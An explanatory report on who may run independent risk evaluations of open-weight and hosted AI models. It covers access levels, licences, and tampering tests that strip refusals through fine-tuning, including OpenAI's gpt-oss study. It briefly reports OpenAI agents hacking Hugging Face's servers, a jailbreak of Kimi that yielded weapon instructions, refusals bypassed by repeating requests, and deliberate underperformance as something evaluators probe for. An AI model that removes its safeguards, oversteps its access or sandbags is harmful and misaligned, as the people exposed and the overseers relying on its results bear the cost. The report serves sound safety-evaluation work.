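# Open-weight and hosted AI models: who may run independent risk evaluations, and what stands in the way

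## Background: reaching a model and being allowed to test it

In an independent risk evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They might test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards against such uses. Outsiders can reach most leading models in one of two ways. Some developers publish the model for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and answer requests through an app or an API, which lets other software send the model text and receive its replies.

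Outsiders who can reach a model may not be allowed to test it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe that most major models are available to the public, either through an API (such as OpenAI's GPT-4o) or as a download (such as Meta's Llama 3.3), so "the key challenge is whether evaluators are permitted to conduct risk evaluations". Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024. The final version came out in June 2025 and does not endorse any particular bill.

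### Who tests, and why outsiders should

A developer that tests its own model is a first-party evaluator. In November 2026, for example, the Chinese company Tencent announced a model called Hy4 along with its own safety results: a score of 30.4 out of 100 on designing biology experiments, and a finding by Tencent's security specialists of no outstanding risk in its ability to attack computer systems (reported by the Vietnamese news site CafeF in *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*). A contractor the developer pays to test a model is a second-party evaluator. Anyone else who tests it is a third-party evaluator, whether a university laboratory, a charity, a government institute or a hobbyist.

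Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons for wanting third parties to test models. The first is scale, since thousands of people are willing to do it, far more than any company hires. The second is diversity. Developers' staff have blind spots because they come from a narrow range of places and backgrounds, often very different from those of the people AI harms most. The third is independence from commercial and contractual ties to the developer.

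The number of testers matters most when testing resembles a search. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals, can take many attempts to find, and more people make more attempts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week on Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and ended up with a version that gave out bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard had alerted Moonshot but had not heard back. The number of volunteers matters much less for a test that needs a secure facility or a large computing budget.

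To argue for independent evaluation, Bommasani and colleagues point to the energy industry, where companies did not fully share what they knew about climate impacts with policymakers or the public. They also want it to be clear whether outsiders who test a model before release are paid by the developer and free to publish their findings. A tester who is independent of the developer can still have an interest in the result. Mindgard's business, for example, is helping organisations defend AI systems, so it may benefit from reporting an alarming jailbreak.

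On this view, companies' terms of service discourage third parties from testing models. The terms often prohibit safety research, and researchers who go ahead risk losing their accounts or even facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from those penalties.

### Weights, hosts and safeguards

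A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. They hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but the release need not include the training data, source code or training methods (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). Licences also vary in what they restrict. "Open source" is a stricter label, which under the Open Source Initiative's definition requires information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) came with the required information.

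A user of a hosted model sends requests to a company's servers and never receives the weights. The host is often the developer, as with OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, but an open-weight model can have many hosts. For example, Meta's Muse Spark Open is available through Google's and Amazon's cloud services and from the Dutch company Nebius, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. An evaluator who rents an open-weight model from a host therefore needs to read both the host's terms and the developer's licence.

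Anyone who holds the weights can also change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a fairly small set of new examples. Companies fine-tune models to suit their own work, and the same technique can weaken a model's refusals.

This is why safeguards differ so much between the two kinds of model. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to decline harmful requests. Others are applied around the model, such as filters on requests and replies, account monitoring by staff, and bans for misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both open and closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are released, the developer can't recall the copies or apply the outside safeguards to everyone who runs the model, and people with the weights can often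 reverse the refusal training easily. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which is jargon for having had the refusals removed.

Strong safeguards can block legitimate testers, because an honest evaluator's request can look exactly like an attacker's. After OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, and that Hugging Face then turned to open-weight models for help.

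### Access, permission and capacity

Bommasani and colleagues write that a third-party evaluator needs access to the model and permission to test it. Models have since grown so large that it makes sense to add a third condition, the capacity to run them.

*Access* means being able to reach the model in the form the test requires. An API key lets an evaluator ask a model questions, but not inspect or freely alter its weights.

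*Permission* means that the rules allow the test. The developer of an open-weight model grants permission in advance through a licence. An evaluator of a hosted model depends on the terms of service, and the company can end her access by closing her account. A researcher who runs downloaded weights on her own machine can't be cut off this way, although the licence may still forbid what she does with them. The law applies to tests of both kinds of model.

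*Capacity* covers the money, hardware and skill to run the test properly. Anyone may download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, the download is about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards, according to CafeF. A small laboratory could have full access and a suitable licence and still be unable to run the model. Renting from a host solves the hardware problem, but the laboratory must then accept the host's rules and trust it to serve the model unaltered.

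With hosted models, the company supplies the hardware and the evaluator pays by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. AISI estimated that one long cyberattack test cost roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Many university groups can afford this, and for them the terms of service are likely to be the harder problem.

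### Open-weight models in late 2026

Use of open-weight models has risen fast. Their share of token traffic on cloud company Vercel's gateway, which connects software to AI models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, Gillin reports. Models from the Chinese developers Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek made up most of the top open models by popularity on Hugging Face at the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report. Z.ai's GLM models belong in the same group. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

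Western developers have responded with their own releases. Nvidia and the American company Reflection both published open models in October (covered in PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*), and the French company Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4. Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Speaking for Meta, Alexandr Wang said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

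How far open models trail closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Open models have trailed by an average of 8 points on this index since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has a separate estimate for cyber skills. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, instead take one open model and look for the closed model it matches.

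| Who measured | What they measured | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | Leading open models | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months, from release dates |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
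| AISI | Long simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models trail the leading hosted models by four months in general ability, and probably by somewhat longer on difficult cyber work. It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

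All of these numbers deserve a little caution. In *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, the team behind the WeirdML benchmark compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. They also warn that outside hosts may serve a degraded version of an open model, which makes it look worse than it is and overstates the gap. Most of the published scores for the newest Chinese releases, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, came from the developers, and CafeF had found no independent tests by 8 November.

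Because of this lag, the models that evaluators can inspect most deeply are usually some months behind the most capable ones. New government rules could also affect which models reach evaluators abroad. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a proposal from China's Ministry of Commerce that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models internationally. The draft would automatically approve open-source technology, and Brand and Lambert thought the alarm about the proposal was overblown.

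Llama 3.3, the California Report's example, is a text model with 70 billion parameters that Meta released in December 2024. Bommasani and colleagues still listed it among the frontier models of March 2025, but it is now old, and testing it would no longer show what the best open models can do. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry, Meta has not disclosed the training data, and users must sign the Llama 3.3 Community License to get the weights. The licence is still worth studying because it shows how a developer can attach rules to a model that anyone may download.

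### Three test plans

What an evaluator needs depends heavily on the test. Three plans, each modelled on work that evaluators really do, make the differences concrete.

In **Plan A**, the evaluator asks a model a fixed set of hazardous-biology questions and records how often it refuses and how often its answers are correct. CAISI ran a similar test on GLM-5.2 and found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. Plan A requires only the ability to send text and read the replies. Its weakness is that when the model refuses a question, the evaluator can't tell whether it knows the answer.

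**Plan B** is a tampering test, an evaluation that modifies the weights. The evaluator fine-tunes the model until it mostly stops refusing, then repeats Plan A with the same questions. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 questions in Plan A and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. If it refuses only 5 after fine-tuning and answers 70 of the remaining 95 correctly, then it already had the knowledge, and refusals caused most of its low score in Plan A. If it answers only 20 correctly after fine-tuning, the evaluator has reason to think it knew little to begin with. The fine-tuning examples should contain no hazardous biology, or the test will measure what the evaluator has just taught the model.

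For an open-weight model, Plan B measures the real risk more closely than Plan A, because anyone who downloads the weights can also weaken the model's safeguards. Plan B is also the most likely to raise legal concerns, because the evaluator temporarily has a model whose safeguards were deliberately weakened.

**Plan C** gives the model cyberattack tasks in a sealed test network. The model works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. AISI's version, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score is the average number of steps it completes. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 did. The simulated network has no active defenders, so a good score does not show that a model could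 successfully attack a well-defended company.

Safeguards can interfere with Plan C too. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused some of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Outside government, Epoch AI ran a related test on real software in October 2026, giving GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

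## Deciding what access the evaluation needs

The access an evaluator needs depends on what she wants to report. If she wants to report that a model refused 80 of 100 dangerous questions, she only has to send it the questions. She may have to retrain the model to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it, which takes either the weights or a company willing to do the training for her.

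*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides outside evaluators' possible access into three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access, where evaluators send inputs and read outputs. AL2 adds grey-box access, which gives them a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to change the model. AL3 is white-box access to everything inside the model. Each level also specifies how much the developer tells evaluators about the model, and all three allow at least 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues had in mind companies that give evaluators access before a release, but the levels are just as useful for planning tests of models that are already public.

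### From text to full weights

Any customer can send a hosted model text and read its replies. An evaluator can use this access to prove that a model can do something dangerous, since one working exploit is enough, but not to prove that it can't. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling can't efficiently cover the range of possible inputs, so the result depends on how well the evaluator prompts the model. Such black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers).

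An ordinary customer of a hosted model gets less than AL1, which includes several things that only the developer can provide. Customers test the product with its filters on, and rate limits may keep them from repeating a test enough times to get a reliable average.

An evaluation may need access to the model's full written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can help an evaluator tell a refusal or half-hearted attempt from a real limit on what the model can do. A wrong answer to a biology question is poor evidence of ignorance if the model first wrote that it shouldn't help, but stronger evidence if its steps mix up two proteins. The steps are not a complete or reliable record of how the model reached its answer, so finding no problem in them is weak evidence that there is none.

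AL1 also includes versions with fewer safeguards. The developer might switch off its filters, or supply a "helpful-only" version that never went through refusal training. The evaluator can compare these with the normal product to estimate how much each safeguard contributes. She learns how the model performs when it doesn't refuse, but not how much better it would get with further training on the dangerous subject.

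Charnock and colleagues put a helpful-only model on the lowest access level, even though it is one of the most sensitive things a company can share, because the evaluator still only exchanges text with it. Their levels are based on how deeply she can look into the model and alter it, not on how useful the access is. For Plan A, the set of biology questions, a helpful-only version would be more useful than most of what AL2 adds.

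AL2 includes token probabilities. Before producing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. An evaluator who can read these probabilities needs far fewer runs. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100). With token probabilities, the evaluator can read the 30% from a single run.

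The gain is larger for rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain reply once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of never producing it. Multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens gives the chance of that exact wording directly. But the same dangerous content can be worded in many ways, and the evaluator still has to run a reasoning model many times because its reasoning differs from one run to the next.

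AL2 also includes fine-tuning through a service. The evaluator uploads examples, and the company trains a copy of the model on them for her to query. This can reveal whether refusals survive further training and whether the model has abilities that prompting missed. AL2 requires *unfiltered* fine-tuning, since a service that screens out harmful examples would block many important tests. Commercial services usually offer much less. According to CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, closed models' APIs generally allow only very limited fine-tuning and inspection, and most of the studies it assessed that fine-tuned or inspected a model needed the weights. If an attempt to draw out a dangerous ability fails on such a service, the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model or the service caused the failure.

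Full access to the weights removes that doubt. The evaluator can train the model by any method and read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. She can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the output. With this access she can train a probe, a small detector for signs of lying or deliberate underperformance, or alter the activations directly to bring out behaviour that no prompt had triggered. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, evaluators had used such methods productively on open models, but no external evaluator had piloted them on a closed one. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model therefore has deeper access to it than outsiders have had to the leading hosted models. Charnock and colleagues believe AL2 is clearly within companies' reach today and regard AL3 as more experimental.

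### Why ordinary questioning gives only a lower bound

An evaluator tries some set of methods on a model, such as plain questions, reworded questions and known jailbreaks, and records the best score that any of them achieves. An attacker can use the same methods and any others open to him. Adding methods can't lower the maximum, so:

best score over the methods tested ≤ best score over all the methods available

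With a hosted model, the company can limit what outsiders can do with the model by filtering requests, banning accounts and keeping the weights to itself. With an open-weight model, outsiders can also change the weights. Researchers have studied fine-tuning most, but other changes include pruning, which deletes parts of the network, and merging the model with another one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that standard input–output tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour, and that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with the developer Z.ai, so it is partly a developer's view of what developers should do.

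Removing a model's safeguards can greatly increase its dangerous capabilities. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of open-source tools with an accompanying study, calls this difference the safety gap. In the worked example for Plan B, the gap was 55 points. The study measured biochemical and cyber capabilities in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap was wider in larger models. That makes sense, because a larger model usually knows more, so its refusals withhold more. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a gap that was small in last year's model will be small in this year's.

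The lower bound applies to the test score, not to harm in the real world. A flawed test can still make a model look more dangerous than it is. ProtocolQA, for example, tests whether models can spot mistakes in laboratory procedures. An early version overestimated performance, and OpenAI had to rerun its models on a corrected version.

A tampering test also doesn't produce a true upper bound, although Tse and colleagues describe the results as tighter upper bounds. The evaluator has only added some methods to those she tested. Her result approaches an upper bound if she is at least as skilled and well funded as the attackers she has in mind, so it is important to say who those attackers are. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) complains that evaluations routinely leave this implicit and proposes describing the attacker in advance by six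 attributes, including technical skill, money and time.

Tse and colleagues explain that a professional team can strip an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. An evaluator interested in amateurs should therefore test the model in the state a professional could leave it in.

### OpenAI's tampering test of gpt-oss

The most thorough published example comes from a developer, OpenAI. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could push the model to the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology,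 a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, who could do substantial further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards.

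In the first part of the attack, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Then they trained it to do well in a particular field. For biology, they combined specialist data with practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they had it solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

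The biology results show that testing the released model can be misleading. On one benchmark of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains across their biology tests partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater skill in biology. On debugging laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

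To judge whether the result was dangerous, they compared it with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had already placed below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit biological knowledge and did worse on the other three internal biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests. On average across these, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

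In cybersecurity, the team kept professional-level challenges out of the training data and used them for the final test, along with five simulated networks. The fine-tuned model again fell short of o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the High capability level in either field.

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, in mid-2025, a capable team at OpenAI could not get gpt-oss to outperform o3 overall. The comparison with other open models is less reliable because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models. As they acknowledge, this understates the other models' worst-case capabilities, and so probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to existing risks.

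METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did an outside review of the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR counts eight as adopted and one as partly addressed. The partly addressed recommendation was to set clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check whether gpt-oss scores below o3, but not whether it scores below OpenAI's thresholds.

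METR also noted that OpenAI had treated one type of attacker as out of scope for the study. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then build on.

Because the weights are public, an independent laboratory could run its own version of the test, but it would lack OpenAI's training system and internal data. Wallace and colleagues also withheld the fine-tuned weights and the detailed procedure. If a weaker attempt failed to make the model dangerous, it would add little to OpenAI's finding, whereas a successful attempt would refute that finding.

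### Removing the knowledge instead of the willingness

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. A developer could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Evaluators can use a tampering test like Plan B to check whether this worked.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried filtering documents about biological threats out of training data. The filter worked in several stages and used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. Filtering significantly reduced what the models knew about biological risk, and they resisted thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. However, the filter also removed many harmless documents. The best summary of these findings is in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk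 Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the study.

Other defences have done much worse. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods applied after a model's initial training hold out for only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them, although the methods' inventors often claim thousands or tens of thousands. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the improvement from filtering training data at roughly a factor of ten.

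OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, for which it filtered out hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After both were trained to stop refusing, they performed about equally well on biology. This may be partly because half the data is still a lot to learn from. Casper and colleagues say the details of the filtering seem to matter, but developers publish too little about theirs for a proper comparison. Filtering out a whole field of science also seems to work better than removing a niche topic.

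O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the answer was in a document supplied with the question, such as a textbook or scientific paper. An evaluator who tests a filtered model without documents or web access may therefore be measuring only what the model remembers, when a real attacker would let it look things up. The gpt-oss team avoided this problem by training and testing with a browser.

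Reporting that a model "resisted 5,000 steps" can give a false sense of security. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker's main difficulty might be finding suitable training data, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is. Researchers haven't agreed whether to measure resistance in steps, tokens, computing power or effort, so a careful evaluator would report several.

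### What developers report

Few developers seem to run tampering tests, so an outside evaluator may need to do more than check their work. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues), published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, argues that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and miss the risk factors that open weights introduce. It proposes four "proportional evaluation" approaches for open-weight models, numbered PE1 to PE4, and uses them to review how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

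Most developers met none of the four requirements, so it looks as if they are still using routines built for closed models or publishing very little about what they do. If most had met three, the problem might have been a single requirement that was too expensive or too strict.

Casper and colleagues reached a similar result with a smaller sample. Among organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face that October and picked the most downloaded model from each. They then recorded how much space each model's technical report gave to five kinds of safety measure. The table covers the two most directly related to tampering.

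| Model and developer | Choosing training data for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite-3.3 (IBM) | A dedicated section | No mention |
| Nemotron-Nano (Nvidia) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | A paragraph | No mention |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | One to three sentences | No mention |
| Gemma3 (Google) | One to three sentences | No mention |
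| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep (LG) | No mention | No mention |
| Llada-8B (GSAI-ML) | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reports mentioned the other three measures: training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or building in ways to trace copies. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may take a measure without reporting it, and that they counted words and did not judge quality. For instance, some of the entries on training data describe later safety training rather than the filtering that seems to resist tampering best.

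The two reviews share an author, Stephen Casper, so they are not fully independent, but they cover different samples and periods. The RAND review runs six months later and includes many more models, and it gives little sign that practice had caught up.

According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 report mentioned none of the five measures, has since released GLM-5.3 in stages, in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access through an API, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were finished. This account comes partly from Z.ai itself, and a staged release doesn't in itself show that anyone tested a tampered version. For most open-weight models, an outside evaluator should assume she may be the first to publish a tampering test.

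### What the weights leave out

Downloading a model gives an evaluator roughly the model access of AL3, but she may have less information about it than AL1 calls for. At AL1, the developer would tell her which topics it excluded from the training data, what standing instructions the model receives in the developer's product, and whether internal tests produced conflicting results. Charnock and colleagues argue that model access and information generally can't substitute for each other. Even an evaluator with the full training data may find it very hard to detect a backdoor just by querying the model, and having the weights can't make up for missing documents.

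The training data matters most for interpreting a high score. If the test questions were in the data, the model may have memorised the answers, and evaluators usually have no way to check. They also can't verify a developer's claim to have filtered out dangerous material, although they can test whether the model behaves as if that material had been removed.

The weights don't include the filters that a developer adds to its own hosted version. Some developers publish companion models for screening requests and replies, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. An evaluator can test these but can't tell from the download which hosts use them or how strictly. Results from the bare weights are a guide to what an attacker with his own hardware could do, but they may not reflect what a teenager would see in the developer's app.

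Evaluators also lack usage logs. No complete set exists for an open-weight model, because the developer can't see how people use their own copies. A company that hosts a closed model has logs, but outsiders rarely see them. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect evidence, such as publicly shared modified versions and patterns of abuse on comparable hosted services. An evaluator can use a tampering test to show that misuse is possible, but she needs evidence of actual use to say how often it happens.

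Finally, the download contains only what the developer chose to release. Intermediate versions from before safety training would let an evaluator see what that training changed, but developers often keep them private. Companies also hold back some stronger models, as Meta has done with Muse Wonder. An evaluator can infer little about those from a clean result on the released model.

### Access for the three plans

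| Plan | Least access that works | What deeper access adds |
|---|---|---|
| A: hazardous-biology questions | Text in and out | A helpful-only version can reveal answers that refusals hide |
| B: fine-tune, then repeat the questions | Unfiltered fine-tuning through a service, or the weights | With the weights, a free choice of training method and a view of the internals |
| C: attack on a simulated network | Text in and out, with tools and generous usage limits | Visible reasoning helps explain failures, and cyber training tests the worst case |

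Plan A suits a hosted model best, because customers face the same refusals and filters as the evaluator. For an open-weight model, an evaluator who wants to discuss misuse should carry out Plan B after Plan A.

Plan B is simplest to carry out with the model's weights, provided the licence allows the fine-tuning. With a hosted model, the evaluator should first check whether the public can fine-tune it. If the company offers fine-tuning to its customers, attackers may be able to use the service too, so she has good reason to push for the test. If it doesn't, the danger Plan B tests for would arise only if someone stole the weights or misused access from inside the company, and she could learn most of what she wants to know from a helpful-only version.

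Plan B is also milder than what OpenAI did to gpt-oss, because it only removes refusals. OpenAI went on to train the model in the dangerous field, which comes closer to showing what a well-funded attacker could turn it into. An evaluator who has only removed refusals should say so and not present her result as the worst case.

Plan C needs long runs more than access to the model's internals. The usage limits on an ordinary account could cut short a run as long as AISI's. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can also train it on practice challenges, as OpenAI did, before testing it in the simulated network. This works only if she keeps the final test out of the training data.

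## Reading the licence of a downloadable model

An evaluator who needs a model's weights should read the licence before downloading them. Meta, for example, gives users of Llama 3.3 broad rights to copy and change the model but forbids a long list of uses, some of which sound much like ordinary risk evaluation.

Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) is the contract between Meta and the user, and the acceptable use policy lists what the user must not do. Both documents appear in full on the Hugging Face download page for Meta's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct*.

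### What Meta grants, and on what conditions

Under Meta's terms, a user accepts the licence by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model, so a researcher who copies the weights from a colleague also accepts it. She may be accepting for herself or, if she has the authority, for her employer. A university researcher should establish which before she clicks, because the licence carries financial risks.

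Section 1(a) allows the user to use, copy, distribute and modify the model and make derivative works from it, anywhere in the world and without paying royalties. Taken alone, this grant covers all three test plans, including the fine-tuning in Plan B. As between her and Meta, she owns the modifications she makes.

Section 1(b) limits this permission. The evaluator's use must comply with the law, including trade rules, and with the acceptable use policy. The policy is a separate document, but the licence incorporates it by reference, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Meta posts the latest version of the policy online, and neither document covers how a change would affect existing users. A careful evaluator saves dated copies of both documents on the day she downloads the weights.

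Section 2 of the licence is aimed at Meta's largest competitors. If a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release, the company and its affiliates have no rights under the licence until Meta grants them. A safety researcher at one of these firms could therefore need Meta's consent to run a test that a student could start immediately.

Under section 6, Meta may terminate the Llama 3.3 licence if an evaluator breaches any of its terms, and the section doesn't mention a warning or a chance to fix the breach. After termination, she must stop using the model and delete it, so she couldn't rerun her tests if someone disputed the results. The licence also ends if she sues anyone on the grounds that the model or its outputs infringe her intellectual property.

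University lawyers may worry more about the indemnity in section 5(c), which requires users to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use or distribution of the model. If an evaluator shares a version of Llama with its refusals removed, and a stranger uses it to harm someone who then sues Meta, Meta could try to recover the cost from the evaluator. The indemnity isn't among the sections that expressly survive termination, so it is arguable whether it covers claims that arise after the licence ends. California law governs the contract, and any dispute must go to the California courts, wherever the evaluator lives.

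### Publishing results and publishing weights

Most evaluators publish only their findings. They don't distribute the model or a product that contains it, so the licence's labelling duties don't apply to them. The licence allows them reasonable and customary use of Meta's names to describe the model, and it doesn't require them to show Meta their results before publishing.

If she shares modified weights, she has to:

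- include a copy of the licence
- display "Built with Llama" prominently on a related website or in the documentation
- keep Meta's copyright notice in a text file with the copies
- begin the new model's name with "Llama"

The naming rule also applies to some models that contain no Llama weights. If an evaluator trains a small classifier on Llama's replies to recognise refusals and then releases it, the classifier's name must start with "Llama". According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not allow people to train other models on Llama's outputs. Meta has permitted it, with attribution, since Llama 3.1.

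The name of a modified Llama model must begin with "Llama", but the use policy prohibits presenting the outputs of models designed to generate unlawful content as associated with Meta or Llama. Someone who trains a version of Llama to produce such content and then publishes its weights would struggle to follow both rules.

### The exclusion of users in the European Union

Under the Llama 3.3 policy, individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there do not receive the section 1(a) rights to any multimodal model, meaning one that handles images or other media as well as text. Llama 3.3 70B handles only text. When a user asked on Hugging Face whether the exclusion covered it, an account for Meta's Llama team replied that the restriction was only for multimodal models (ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). A laboratory in Paris can therefore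 accept this model's licence on the same terms as one in Boston.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same exclusion, which would matter to a European laboratory that wanted to test how the model responds to dangerous images. Meta explains in its FAQ that the exclusion depends on the licensee's location. An employee who lives in the EU may work with a multimodal Llama model for a company based elsewhere, but may not use it for her own projects. She may still use someone else's product that contains the model. The clause covers individuals and companies but doesn't mention universities, so a European university should ask Meta before assuming it is exempt.

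### The bans that touch risk evaluation

Three of the forbidden uses bear directly on the test plans.

Under the *circumvention ban*, users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". They also may not switch on functions that Meta has turned off, or help others do any of this.

Under the *malicious code ban*, users may not create malware, help create it, or do anything else that could impair the working of a website or computer system.

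The *weapons ban* is part of a wider prohibition on activities that risk death or bodily harm. Prohibited uses include those related to weapons development and to materials or activities covered by the US statutes on biological and chemical weapons.

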